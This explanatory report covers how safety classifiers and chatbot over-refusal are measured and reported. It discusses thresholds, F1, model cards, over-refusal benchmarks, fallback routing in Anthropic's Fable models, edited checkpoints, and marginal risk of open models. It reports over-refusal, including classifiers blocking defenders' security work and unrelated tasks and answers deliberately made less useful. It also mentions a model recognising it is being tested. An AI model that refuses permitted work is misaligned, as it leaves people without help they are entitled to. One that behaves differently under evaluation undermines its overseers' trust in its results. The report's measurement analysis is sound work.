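The higher threshold misses 150 more harmful requests but blocks 17,982 fewer harmless ones, or about 120 fewer for each extra miss. The lower threshold is better only if missing a harmful request is more than about 120 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That may well be true of requests about nerve agents, but it is hardly true of requests for rude jokes. The operator can see this tradeoff from the measures but can't choose a threshold from them alone.

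### Why one F1 figure is not enough

F1 depends on the share of harmful items in the test set. If π is that share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

On a balanced test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the lower threshold in the example would have an F1 of 96.4% and the higher one 88.8%. On the chatbot's real traffic, the lower threshold's F1 would be 8.7% and the higher one's 42.1%, even though each threshold's recall and false-positive rate had not changed. Someone who used the balanced test to choose the threshold with the better F1 would therefore get the worse one in use.

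Two classifiers can also have almost the same F1 but make very different mistakes. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 classifiers on 79,331 prompts, 54.7% of them unsafe. It reports recall, precision and F1, and the false-positive rates below are calculated from those figures and the unsafe share.

| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
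|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 46.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 6.9% | 61.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5% | 11.9% | 58.6% |
| PoliteGuard | 58.7% | 53.7% | 57.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 11.0% | 46.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 24.9% | 7.2% | 38.0% |

ShieldGemma and PoliteGuard are less than one point apart on F1, but PoliteGuard flagged more than four times as large a share of the safe prompts. (The paper's chart of confusion matrices implies higher false-positive rates for several models, such as 27% for Llama Guard 4, but its accuracy figures fit only the lower rates.)

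The two Qwen Guard rows come from the same model. It has a third label, "controversial", and the user has to decide whether to block or allow prompts with that label. Harsh and colleagues chose to block them because they regard missed harm as worse than a false alarm. This moved Qwen Guard from tenth place to first on recall, but it also meant blocking nearly half the safe prompts, which few products could tolerate.

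Real traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms than the test prompts did, because many of the safe test prompts were borderline. All the safe prompts came from a collection with automatic toxicity scores, and Harsh and colleagues called a prompt unsafe if its highest score exceeded 0.5. About four-fifths of the safe prompts scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

When Harsh and colleagues raised the cut-off for these labels from 0.3 to 0.7, Qwen Guard's precision fell from 96.5% to 33.8% and its F1 from 81.9% to 49.4%. The scores fell because the definition of "unsafe" changed, while the model's decisions stayed the same.

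### What the 2019 proposal asked for

Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed model cards, ask card authors to report which decision thresholds they used and why. For digital cards, they recommend a slider that shows results at different thresholds, which would let readers answer most of the questions above.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommended reporting four error rates for classifiers and explaining which ones the developers had prioritised. Their example is surveillance, where the people watching want few misses and the people being watched want few false alarms. The four rates are the false-positive rate; the false-negative rate, which is 1 minus recall; the false discovery rate, which is 1 minus precision; and the false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged items that are harmful. In the chatbot example, the false omission rate is about 1 in 20,000 at the lower threshold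 and 1 in 5,000 at the higher one.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards, only one of which reports results at a specific threshold. That card, for a smile detector, gives four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, all between 0.04 and 0.14. The other, for the TOXICITY comment classifier, uses a measure that summarises performance over all thresholds. This measure is useful for comparing versions of a model, but a website that has to pick one threshold can't use it to work out how many comments it would block.

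Later templates still include this item. For example, *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) has authors describe their thresholds and the reasons for them.

### What current cards disclose

Most current cards for safety classifiers report F1 at a single setting.

| Classifier | Default threshold | Full curve | Harmful share of test set | Results by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
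| Shieldstral | 0.5, adjustable | No | No | Averages on the card, single languages in the technical report |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Returns a label | No | No | No |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Returns a label | No | Only for three sets that NVIDIA assumes are entirely safe | Averages over multilingual tests |
| Llama Guard 4 | Returns a label | One point | Not given with the results | Apparently English and other languages separately |

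Mistral's model card for *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* includes code with a default threshold of 0.5, which users can change. Mistral recommends also setting the strictness in the prompt, by asking for a strict, moderate or lenient judgement. Users can therefore move the operating point in two ways, but the card reports results for only one threshold.

Mistral's launch post, *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), calls the score "calibrated", which usually means that about 80% of messages scoring 0.8 are harmful. Neither the post nor the card includes a test of this. Even if the score were calibrated on the test data, it would probably be too high for a service where a much smaller share of messages is harmful.

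The technical report illustrates how little a threshold of 0.5 means by itself. Calvi and colleagues compared several versions of the model on a validation set. The version trained only on public data had a precision of 90.8% and a recall of 46.0%. Adding generated examples to the training data changed these to 75.9% and 95.0%, and the final mixture of checkpoints reached 92.0% and 85.7%. A user who replaces one version of a classifier with another and keeps the threshold may get quite different behaviour.

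Calvi and colleagues don't state the share of violations in that validation set, but the untrained base model never flagged anything and was right 37.8% of the time, so the other 62.2% of items must have been violations.

Shieldstral's reported F1 for prompts is 91.4% in English, 77.9% in Arabic and 55.5% in Indonesian. Its model card lists Arabic as a supported language, but not Indonesian. F1 alone does not show whether the classifier misses harmful Indonesian prompts or flags harmless ones, and an operator would need to know that before changing the threshold.

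Mistral's footnotes give the settings of the rival models. For the larger Qwen3Guard, Mistral averaged the results of counting "controversial" as safe and as unsafe, although nobody can run a classifier at the average of two operating points.

**ShieldGemma.** Google's ShieldGemma also produces a score, and Mistral ran the 9-billion-parameter version at a threshold of 0.5 too. Its F1 was 46.0% on one set of prompts and 78.6% on another. The lower figure may reflect a poor choice of threshold rather than a weakness in separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Harsh and colleagues' test, the smaller ShieldGemma missed more than half the unsafe prompts, but 82% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe, so a lower threshold might have worked better.

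NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a classifier that labels prompts and replies "harmful" or "unharmful" under a policy that the user can replace. The main measure is F1 for the harmful class, with reasoning on or off. Reasoning raised the average F1 on custom policies from 85.7% to 86.8%, but lowered F1 on one set of replies from 76.8% to 73.2%. The card does not show whether reasoning made the model stricter or more lenient. On the page for the hosted version, NVIDIA advises developers to test the model on their own policies before using it in production, and they would have to do so to learn its false-positive or false-negative rate.

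The card for a newer model, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), is better because it also reports accuracy, as well as false-positive rates on three general question-answering sets that NVIDIA assumes contain nothing harmful. The rates are 3% on 10,500 items, 6% on 5,188 and 0.1% on 3,088. These sets consist of questions about images and documents, so they probably contain few of the harmless requests that sound alarming, which classifiers tend to get wrong.

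Accuracy also makes some of the F1 figures easier to interpret. On MM-SafetyBench, the model's accuracy is 55% and its F1 is 71%, which is consistent with every item being harmful. In that case, precision would be 100% and accuracy would equal recall, so an F1 of 71% would mean that the classifier missed 45% of the items.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model. It has 12 billion parameters and, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, labels content as safe or unsafe in its text output and lists any categories the content violates.

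The copy of the model's card hosted by NVIDIA is the only one of the four cards to give both recall and the false-positive rate. For filtering a chatbot's replies, the first row of results, apparently for English, has a recall of 69%, a false-positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61%. Recall is 4 points higher than Llama Guard 3's and the false-positive rate is 3 points lower, so the new model is better on both measures. The second row, apparently for other languages, has a recall of 43% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The model seems to flag fewer replies outside English, whether harmful or harmless, which the fall in F1 from 61% to 51% would not show.

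If the English rates held for a million replies of which 1,000 were harmful, Llama Guard 4 would flag 690 harmful replies and 109,890 harmless ones. The real number of false positives would probably be lower, because Meta used an in-house test set that may contain many difficult cases. Harsh and colleagues found a similar false-positive rate on their prompts but less than half the recall, so even when a card gives both rates, readers can't use them to predict performance on different material.

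### Why gpt-oss-safeguard has no fixed operating point

The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, apply whatever policy the user writes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site looking for fake reviews. The model reads the policy and the content, reasons about them in text and returns a decision.

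The policy largely does what a threshold does elsewhere. Adding an exception for fiction or news should reduce false alarms but may let through harmful requests disguised as stories. Unlike a threshold, a policy can't be adjusted along a scale, so a user who wants slightly fewer false alarms has to rewrite a sentence and test again. The new wording may also change decisions the user was happy with.

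The user can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. More reasoning may help with exceptions and difficult cases, but it is slower and costs more. The mixed results for NVIDIA's reasoning switch suggest that more reasoning could raise or lower recall and the false-positive rate.

The technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), has three sets of classification results:

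| Model | Accuracy on several policies at once | F1, OpenAI moderation set (2022) | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

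The first column understates the model's accuracy on individual policies, because OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about every policy. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used. If errors were independent, an overall accuracy of about 46% would correspond to about 86% on each of five policies, or about 93% on each of ten.

The results don't include recall, false-positive rates or the reasoning effort for these tests. OpenAI used its internal policies for the moderation set and a short prompt adapted from them for ToxicChat, but it printed neither in the report. An outsider who downloads the same weights and public test data still can't reproduce the operating point. The report does give results by language and reasoning effort, but those measure how well the models answer general-knowledge questions in chat.

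Results from outside OpenAI vary widely. Mistral ran the 20-billion-parameter model at high reasoning effort and got an F1 of 84.0% on the moderation set and 79.8% on ToxicChat, close to OpenAI's figures. Harsh and colleagues got an F1 of 38.0% on their own prompts, with a recall of only 24.9%. They suggest that developers may train larger models to be more cautious about flagging, but the policy is at least as plausible an explanation. Recall was lowest for profanity, at 8.6%, and many reasonable policies allow swearing. If the policy did not forbid it, the model was right to let those prompts through, and the test counted them as misses because its labels followed different rules.

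OpenAI combines operating points. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall, then uses Safety Reasoner to review what they flag. In the chatbot example, suppose that a second classifier is run on the 20,930 requests flagged at the lower threshold, and that it flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. It would keep 855 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, raising precision from 4.5% to 46% but lowering overall recall to 85.5%. Low precision at the first stage is therefore not a fault in itself, although the 5% figure may be optimistic because the harmless requests that reach the second classifier are the hardest to classify.

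This arrangement also saves some computing power, but in some recent launches OpenAI still used up to 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Recall and specificity in the same comparison

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is a comparison by the testing company Artificial Analysis, made in partnership with NVIDIA, whose classifiers are among the models tested. Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently. It gave every model the same 7,232 prompts from three public sets and converted each answer to "safe" or "unsafe".

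Artificial Analysis's headline figure is an average F1, but a separate chart plots recall against specificity. Some models catch more unsafe prompts but also block more safe ones, so Artificial Analysis doesn't name a single best model. It advises consumer chat services and creative tools to favour specificity, and clinical tools and child-safety systems to favour recall.

The three test sets differ in the share of prompts that are harmful, which affects the average. About 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic. In XSTest, a set designed to reveal over-refusal, 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95% on both would have an F1 of about 65% on ToxicChat and 86% on XSTest. Artificial Analysis gives each set equal weight, so XSTest's 450 prompts count for as much as ToxicChat's 5,083. It also publishes the composition of these two sets, so readers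 can allow for the difference.

Artificial Analysis disclosed more about its policies than OpenAI did. It published the full text it gave gpt-oss-safeguard, which lists nine kinds of forbidden content (profanity is not one of them), an exception for harmless mentions of sensitive topics, and six examples with the correct answers. Anyone can rerun the same policy or change one line and measure the effect, although Artificial Analysis does not state the reasoning effort alongside it. The test covered only users' prompts, so the results don't show how the models judge a chatbot's replies.

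### A minimal record

A card would need only a few more lines for someone else to reproduce an operating point:

- **Model:** the exact version of the weights, any compression, and the chat template.
- **Input:** the full prompt and policy, the reasoning effort, and whether the classifier judged prompts, replies or both.
- **Decision rule:** the threshold, the treatment of middle labels such as "controversial", and what happens when the software can't read the answer.
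- **Test set:** its name and version, the number of harmful and harmless items, and how somebody decided which were which.
- **Results:** the four counts (TP, FP, FN and TN), overall and for each language.
- **Reason:** why the developers chose this setting, and which kind of error they were more anxious to avoid.

Harsh and colleagues left unreadable answers out of their results. A live service that gets an unreadable answer still has to block the message or let it through, and either choice changes the error rates.

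The four counts are more useful than F1 because a reader can calculate every other measure from them. A user who can reasonably estimate what share of their own traffic is harmful can also use the resulting recall and false-positive rate to estimate precision on that traffic.

Counts also show how precise a rate can be. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so one false alarm is a rate of 0.4%, and the set is too small to confirm a rate of 0.2%. Even a classifier that flagged none of 1,500 harmless prompts could have an actual false-positive rate of about 0.2%. At that rate, about 2,000 of every million harmless requests would be blocked.

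For a classifier that produces scores, the developer could also publish the score and correct label of every test item. The file would need only two columns and could leave out the harmful prompts. Users could then calculate the four counts at any threshold, or build the slider that Mitchell and colleagues suggested.

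## How over-refusal is measured and reported

Before evaluators can report how often a chatbot refuses harmless requests, they have to decide which replies count as refusals. A chatbot replies in prose, and it may decline outright, help with half of the request, or lecture the user and then help anyway. When a classifier blocks harmless messages, the mistakes are easy to count because its output is a label.

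### From prompts to a percentage

A tester collects acceptable requests that look as though they might be harmful, sends them to the model, sorts the answers and divides:

over-refusal rate = acceptable requests refused / acceptable requests sent

The over-refusal rate is calculated like a classifier's false-positive rate, as the share of acceptable requests that a model refuses. It is harder to decide which requests are acceptable and which answers count as refusals, and developers differ on both.

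Over-refusal tests need prompts that look suspicious, because nearly every model would score close to zero on everyday requests and the test could not distinguish between models. An over-refusal rate therefore does not estimate how often a model refuses ordinary users. A model that refuses 5% of a difficult test set might refuse only one everyday request in several thousand.

### XSTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject

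XSTest is a small, widely used set of prompts that Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand in 2023. Artificial Analysis describes its 250 safe prompts as containing words that often appear in unsafe requests, and its 200 unsafe prompts as a contrast. The safe prompts are divided into ten types of 25 each. One type relies on double meanings, such as a safe prompt about where to buy a can of coke, paired with an unsafe one about buying a gram. Others are about historical violence or the private lives of fictional characters.

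XSTest's best feature is that it pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, so a model can't do well on both by reacting to a word like "coke". But the prompts are short, simple and in English, and they mostly test whether a model overreacts to single words, which recent models seldom do. They have also been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not. A model might also recognise the test, because XSTest's style would be easy to spot. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. A poor score is therefore more informative than a good one.

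OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues (2024), is far larger, with about 80,000 prompts in ten categories. They had a language model write harmful requests and then rewrite them as borderline but acceptable ones. Other models voted on whether each rewrite was acceptable. OR-Bench also includes a harder subset of just over 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused, and 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

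Automation made that scale possible, but models supplied most of the labels. Some of the "acceptable" prompts are debatable, and refusing them lowers a cautious model's score. The hard subset is also biased, because Cui and colleagues chose prompts that particular 2024 models had refused. A newer model that wrongly refuses different prompts may therefore look better than it is.

FalseReject, a 2025 successor by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, has about 16,000 prompts in 44 categories. Most are for training models to refuse less, and a separate set of about 1,100, checked by people, is for testing. Both sets came from the same process, so a developer who trains on the training prompts should do well on the test but may not do better on anything else.

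Many developers use private test sets instead. These are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't check whether the prompts are acceptable or how difficult they are.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The easiest way to detect refusals is to search each answer for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Keyword matching gives the same result every time, but it makes mistakes. It may count an answer as a refusal because it opens with "I'm sorry to hear about your diagnosis", even if it then gives full advice, and it may miss a refusal that politely changes the subject.

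A second language model can judge the whole answer instead. This is usually more accurate, but the measured refusal rate depends on the judge, its version and its instructions, as misalignment scores do. Cui and colleagues used keywords on the full OR-Bench set, where a model judge would have been expensive, and a model judge on the smaller sets.

Measuring over-refusal requires a rule for whether partial refusals count. Röttger and colleagues sorted answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Suppose a model fully refuses 8 of the 250 safe prompts and partially refuses another 12. Its over-refusal rate is 3.2% if partial refusals don't count and 8.0% if they do.

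The system prompt can change the result without any change to the weights. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused considerably fewer safe prompts once they removed Meta's default system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a long model card of the kind usually written for hosted models, reports a difference on harmful requests. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them with no system prompt and to 99.53% with the prompt that Anthropic uses on its own website. Instructions that make a model more careful with harmful requests may also make it more careful with harmless ones, so testers should measure both under the same prompt.

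Finally, the tester has to decide whether to count requests blocked by a separate classifier. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the results describe the model alone, while users deal with the whole system. If a model refuses 0.5% of acceptable requests and a classifier blocks 3% of the rest, users get no answer to about 3.5% of acceptable requests.

The term "false positive" can have a narrow meaning. Anthropic uses it for requests that the classifier "is not intended to block". Fable 5.1's classifiers are meant to block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers use this technique more than defenders do, though Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons for it. Blocking a security researcher who has such a reason would therefore not count as a false positive, but the researcher would be justified in calling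 it an over-refusal.

### Eight refusals in 250 prompts

Suppose a model refuses 8 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, a rate of 3.2%. A different 250 prompts of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different number. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small rates, estimates the range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.032 and n = 250, the interval runs from about 1.6% to 6.2%.

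Suppose one model refuses 8 of 250 safe prompts (3.2%) and another refuses 4 (1.6%). A chart would show half as much over-refusal for the second model, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 4.0% and overlaps the first model's. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly −1.1 to 4.3 percentage points, which includes zero.

Comparing the models prompt by prompt is more sensitive, because both received the same questions. But even if the rival's four refusals were all among the first model's eight, the models would disagree on only four prompts, and four disagreements in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. Reliably distinguishing a refusal rate of 3.2% from one of 1.6% takes around 1,400 separate prompts per model.

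The real uncertainty is larger than the interval. XSTest's prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones, and a model that wrongly refuses one is likely to wrongly refuse others in the same group. As with the home-repair model, asking each question many times does not increase the number of distinct questions. The interval also doesn't account for labeling errors. If five of the "safe" prompts were actually unacceptable, a model that refused only those five would be behaving perfectly but would still have a 2% over-refusal rate.

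### What developers report

Anthropic publishes results for both harmless and harmful requests. *Section 8*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the over-refusal rates of three Claude models: 0.06% for Mythos Preview, 0.41% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71% for Opus 4.6. It also gives the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests for two of these models. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives the share of harmful requests on which the model failed.

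| Model | Acceptable requests refused | Harmful requests on which the model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71% | 0.73% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.06% | 2.16% |

For every 10,000 requests of each kind, Mythos Preview refused 65 fewer acceptable ones than Opus 4.6 but failed on 143 more harmful ones. Someone who saw only the over-refusal results would therefore think it a clear improvement. Almost all of the additional failures came from questions about illegal drugs, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Someone who cares mainly about weapons could reasonably regard the two models as equally safe, but could not tell this from the overall figures.

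The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a similar pattern. Anthropic describes over-refusal as rare on harmless requests about sensitive topics. For harmful requests, it tested prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and gave margins of error. Subtracting its harmless-response rates from 100% again gives the share of requests on which each model failed:

| Model | Failures with no system prompt | Failures on Anthropic's website |
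|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% (± 0.21) | 0.46% (± 0.07) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% (± 0.73) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% (± 0.16) | 1.46% (± 0.14) |

Without a system prompt, the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 is well outside the margins of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the website, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 are indistinguishable, and both do better than Opus 5. The ranking therefore depends on which product someone uses.

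An average over every sensitive topic can also hide a change in one kind of work. In tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more of the acceptable ones. A programmer choosing between the two models would learn more from that comparison than from the average.

Other developers report only how their models respond to harmful requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports an answer rate of 0.00 on harmful requests in the company's refusal test, with or without reasoning. A model that refused every request would get the same score. xAI also says that reasoning about its policy makes the model more precise, so that it refuses only requests with clear harmful intent. That may be true, but the card has no over-refusal figure to support it.

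Thinking Machines built a test for its open-weight Inkling models that paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The test could have shown how often the models refuse each kind of prompt, but the company reports only, in its release post, that the results were in line with those of other open-weight models. Users therefore can't tell whether the Inkling models, or the others, refuse too much in, for example, Hindi.

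### Answering the safe part of a request

A refusal rate works best as a measure when a model either helps or declines. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method that aims for responses between the two. Earlier training taught models to comply or refuse depending on whether the request was acceptable. The new method instead scores the answer. It penalises unsafe answers, more heavily when they are more dangerous, and rewards safe ones for being helpful. If a user asks what electrical current is needed to set off a firework, a model trained this way might explain the general safety rules but leave out the exact specifications.

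Answering a request but leaving out some details is often better for the user than a flat refusal, but it makes the over-refusal rate harder to interpret. A model that never declines can have a rate of zero and still give professionals answers too vague to use. Counting every omission as a refusal can overstate over-refusal, since leaving out a dangerous detail may be the right choice.

Partial answers to harmful requests are also hard to grade. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 tended to refuse an explicit request and then give closely related practical detail. In one case, it declined to name a dose of a drug for injection but described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many such answers as failures, even though they discouraged drug use. A charity that works with drug users might consider the same answer good advice.

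For models like these, it makes more sense to score each answer twice, once for the harm it could do and once for how well it meets the legitimate part of the request. This takes more work, and the helpfulness score needs a judge who knows the subject. A chemist can notice that an answer omits a crucial step, which a keyword search would miss.

### Passing requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 complicates the count of over-refusals in another way. Its classifiers divert flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer, often a good one. The classifiers cover hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as apparent attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that Anthropic informs the user each time a request is diverted.

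Measured over-refusal rates depend heavily on whether a fallback to another model counts as a refusal. Anthropic defines over-refusal as refusing to respond to benign prompts, and reports very low rates of it for Fable 5 on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. In a statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the company also said that over 95% of sessions involved no fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from two outside testers. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in place of Fable 5, most of them science questions. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity.

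| Result for Fable 5 | What the tester counted |
|---|---|
| Very low | Refusals of benign prompts on general policy topics |
| Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback |
| About 8% | Tasks in a general index that Opus 4.8 answered |
| Nearly 100% | Refusals of questions about biology and cybersecurity |

All four can be correct because they differ in their prompts, what they count as a refusal, and their units. If a typical session had ten requests, each with the same independent chance of a fallback, 5% of sessions would correspond to only about 0.5% of requests. But fallbacks are not spread evenly across users, so a biologist may see them on most requests while a novelist never sees one.

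The two testers also scored the fallbacks differently. Artificial Analysis included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one score that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Publishing both is useful because the difference is the share of all tasks that Fable 5 refused and the weaker Opus 4.8 got right. Scores of 70% and 62%, for instance, would put that share at 8%.

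Comparing two versions of the same model gives a more practical measure of the harm from over-refusal. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, like their predecessors, differ only in their safeguards. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and that Anthropic's footnote attributes the gap to hacking safeguards. According to paddo, the affected tasks were unrelated to hacking. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, they must have interfered with at least 5.1% of the tasks, and probably more, since the weaker model that received those tasks presumably solved some of them. This measure counts only the interruptions that cause a task to fail.

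Some safeguards would not show up in any of these counts. Interconnects quotes a passage from Fable 5's system card about measures that limit the model's effectiveness on requests to develop leading language models. A deliberately less useful answer is neither a refusal nor a visible fallback, so a tester could find it only by comparing answers with those from a version without the restriction.

Any measurement of a hosted system also needs a date. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test that put harmless exam questions to Fable 5 and, as a control, to Opus 4.8. The control helps separate blocks by Fable 5's classifier from refusals that any Claude model might give. The write-up warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model, and the company soon did so. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026)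 reported on 7 August that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. The model's name stayed the same, so anyone relying on a June result would have been badly out of date. The figures for Fable 5 don't carry over to Fable 5.2 either, although Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement of one model with two sets of safeguards.

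Routing also matters when measuring harmful answers, because a dangerous answer from the fallback model still comes from the product. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model, so testing only the stronger model would have missed them.

### Why an edited checkpoint needs both figures

The easiest way to get an over-refusal rate of zero is to answer everything. An edited checkpoint therefore needs a second figure, harmful compliance, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers in a harmful way. Suppose someone runs XSTest on a public model and on three edited versions of it:

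| Checkpoint | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 of 250 (8.0%) | 6 of 200 (3.0%) |
| Edit A | 2 of 250 (0.8%) | 180 of 200 (90.0%) |
| Edit B | 6 of 250 (2.4%) | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| Edit C | 60 of 250 (24.0%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |

Edit A has the lowest over-refusal rate, and a model card could truthfully describe it as refusing far fewer harmless requests, but the second column shows that it has lost nearly all its refusals. Edit B has become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is what most users who complain about over-refusal want. Edit C is simply more cautious. Without the second column, a reader could mistake A and B for the same kind of improvement.

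Both figures should be measured with the same judge and system prompt as the original model's. The answers should also be checked for coherence, because an edit that damages a model can make it produce nonsense, which a keyword search would count as perfect compliance. Reporting results by topic also helps, since one answer about nerve agents matters more than several about shoplifting.

Over-refusal and harmful-compliance rates have a different use for a helpful-only variant, which is meant to have low over-refusal and high harmful compliance. Publishing both rates would reveal a faulty variant such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which still refused many harmful prompts.

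Reporting how often a model refuses harmful requests without reporting how often it refuses harmless ones is just as misleading. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests on hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't tell from this figure alone how much of the apparent gain in safety came from better judgement and how much from a general reluctance to discuss hacking.

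### Who bears the cost of caution

People who defend computers often send the same requests as people who attack them, so much of the harm from over-refusal falls on defenders. To measure this, Anthropic sampled real hacking-related sessions from two older Claude models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many the newer models' classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked far fewer than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This test probably measures the harm better than XSTest does, because the requests came from people doing their jobs, but it leaves out anyone who had already stopped using Claude.

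Restrictions can delay defensive work even when a model refuses no requests. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it planned to offer the model's advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers first and to more defenders later. Over-refusal also gives some people a reason to look for a model without safeguards.

Defenders of over-refusal argue that a few successful attacks could do more damage than a very large number of unnecessary refusals, and that a classifier can't detect a user's intentions. Anthropic continued to block some harmless uses of Fable 5.1 as a safety margin, because the model is better at hacking than its predecessors and the classifiers still make mistakes. Defenders also question critics' baseline. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that Anthropic had decided in April not to release Mythos to the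 public. If the realistic alternative to Fable 5 was having only Opus 4.8, a user who gets Opus 4.8 in 5% of sessions is still much better off.

That argument holds for the average user but not for the biologist, who got the weaker model for nearly everything and so gained very little from the release. It also doesn't establish that the first setting was right. Anthropic removed about 85% of the biology blocks within two months while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, which suggests that many of the original blocks added little safety. The public can't confirm this without knowing how many harmful requests the looser classifier now misses.

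## What removing safeguards adds to risk, and how available it already is

Chatbots that refuse too much give some people a reason to look for a model that refuses nothing, and such models are easy to find. How much danger these models add depends on what those people could already do without them.

### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing added risk, based on threat modelling in computer security. An analyst goes through the steps separately for each kind of misuse. One of the paper's worked examples is a hacker who uses an open model to find flaws in software.

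| Step | What the analyst has to establish | The example, as of early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Hackers, from individuals to states, search software for flaws |
| 2. Existing risk | How bad the problem is without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw |
| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws |
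| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add, on the evidence | No known case of a criminal succeeding this way |
| 5. Ease of defence | How well defenders could adapt | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in this case. The same steps led them to the opposite conclusion for sexual images faked from pictures of real people. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but someone could customise an open image model to depict a particular person, and others could then use it without any skill. Some victims were already known, and nobody could recall the software.

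They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and judged six of the studies incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but none of them shows by itself that open models increase the risk. This also helps explain why the debate over open models had made little progress, since people were addressing different steps and treating the result as an answer to the whole question.

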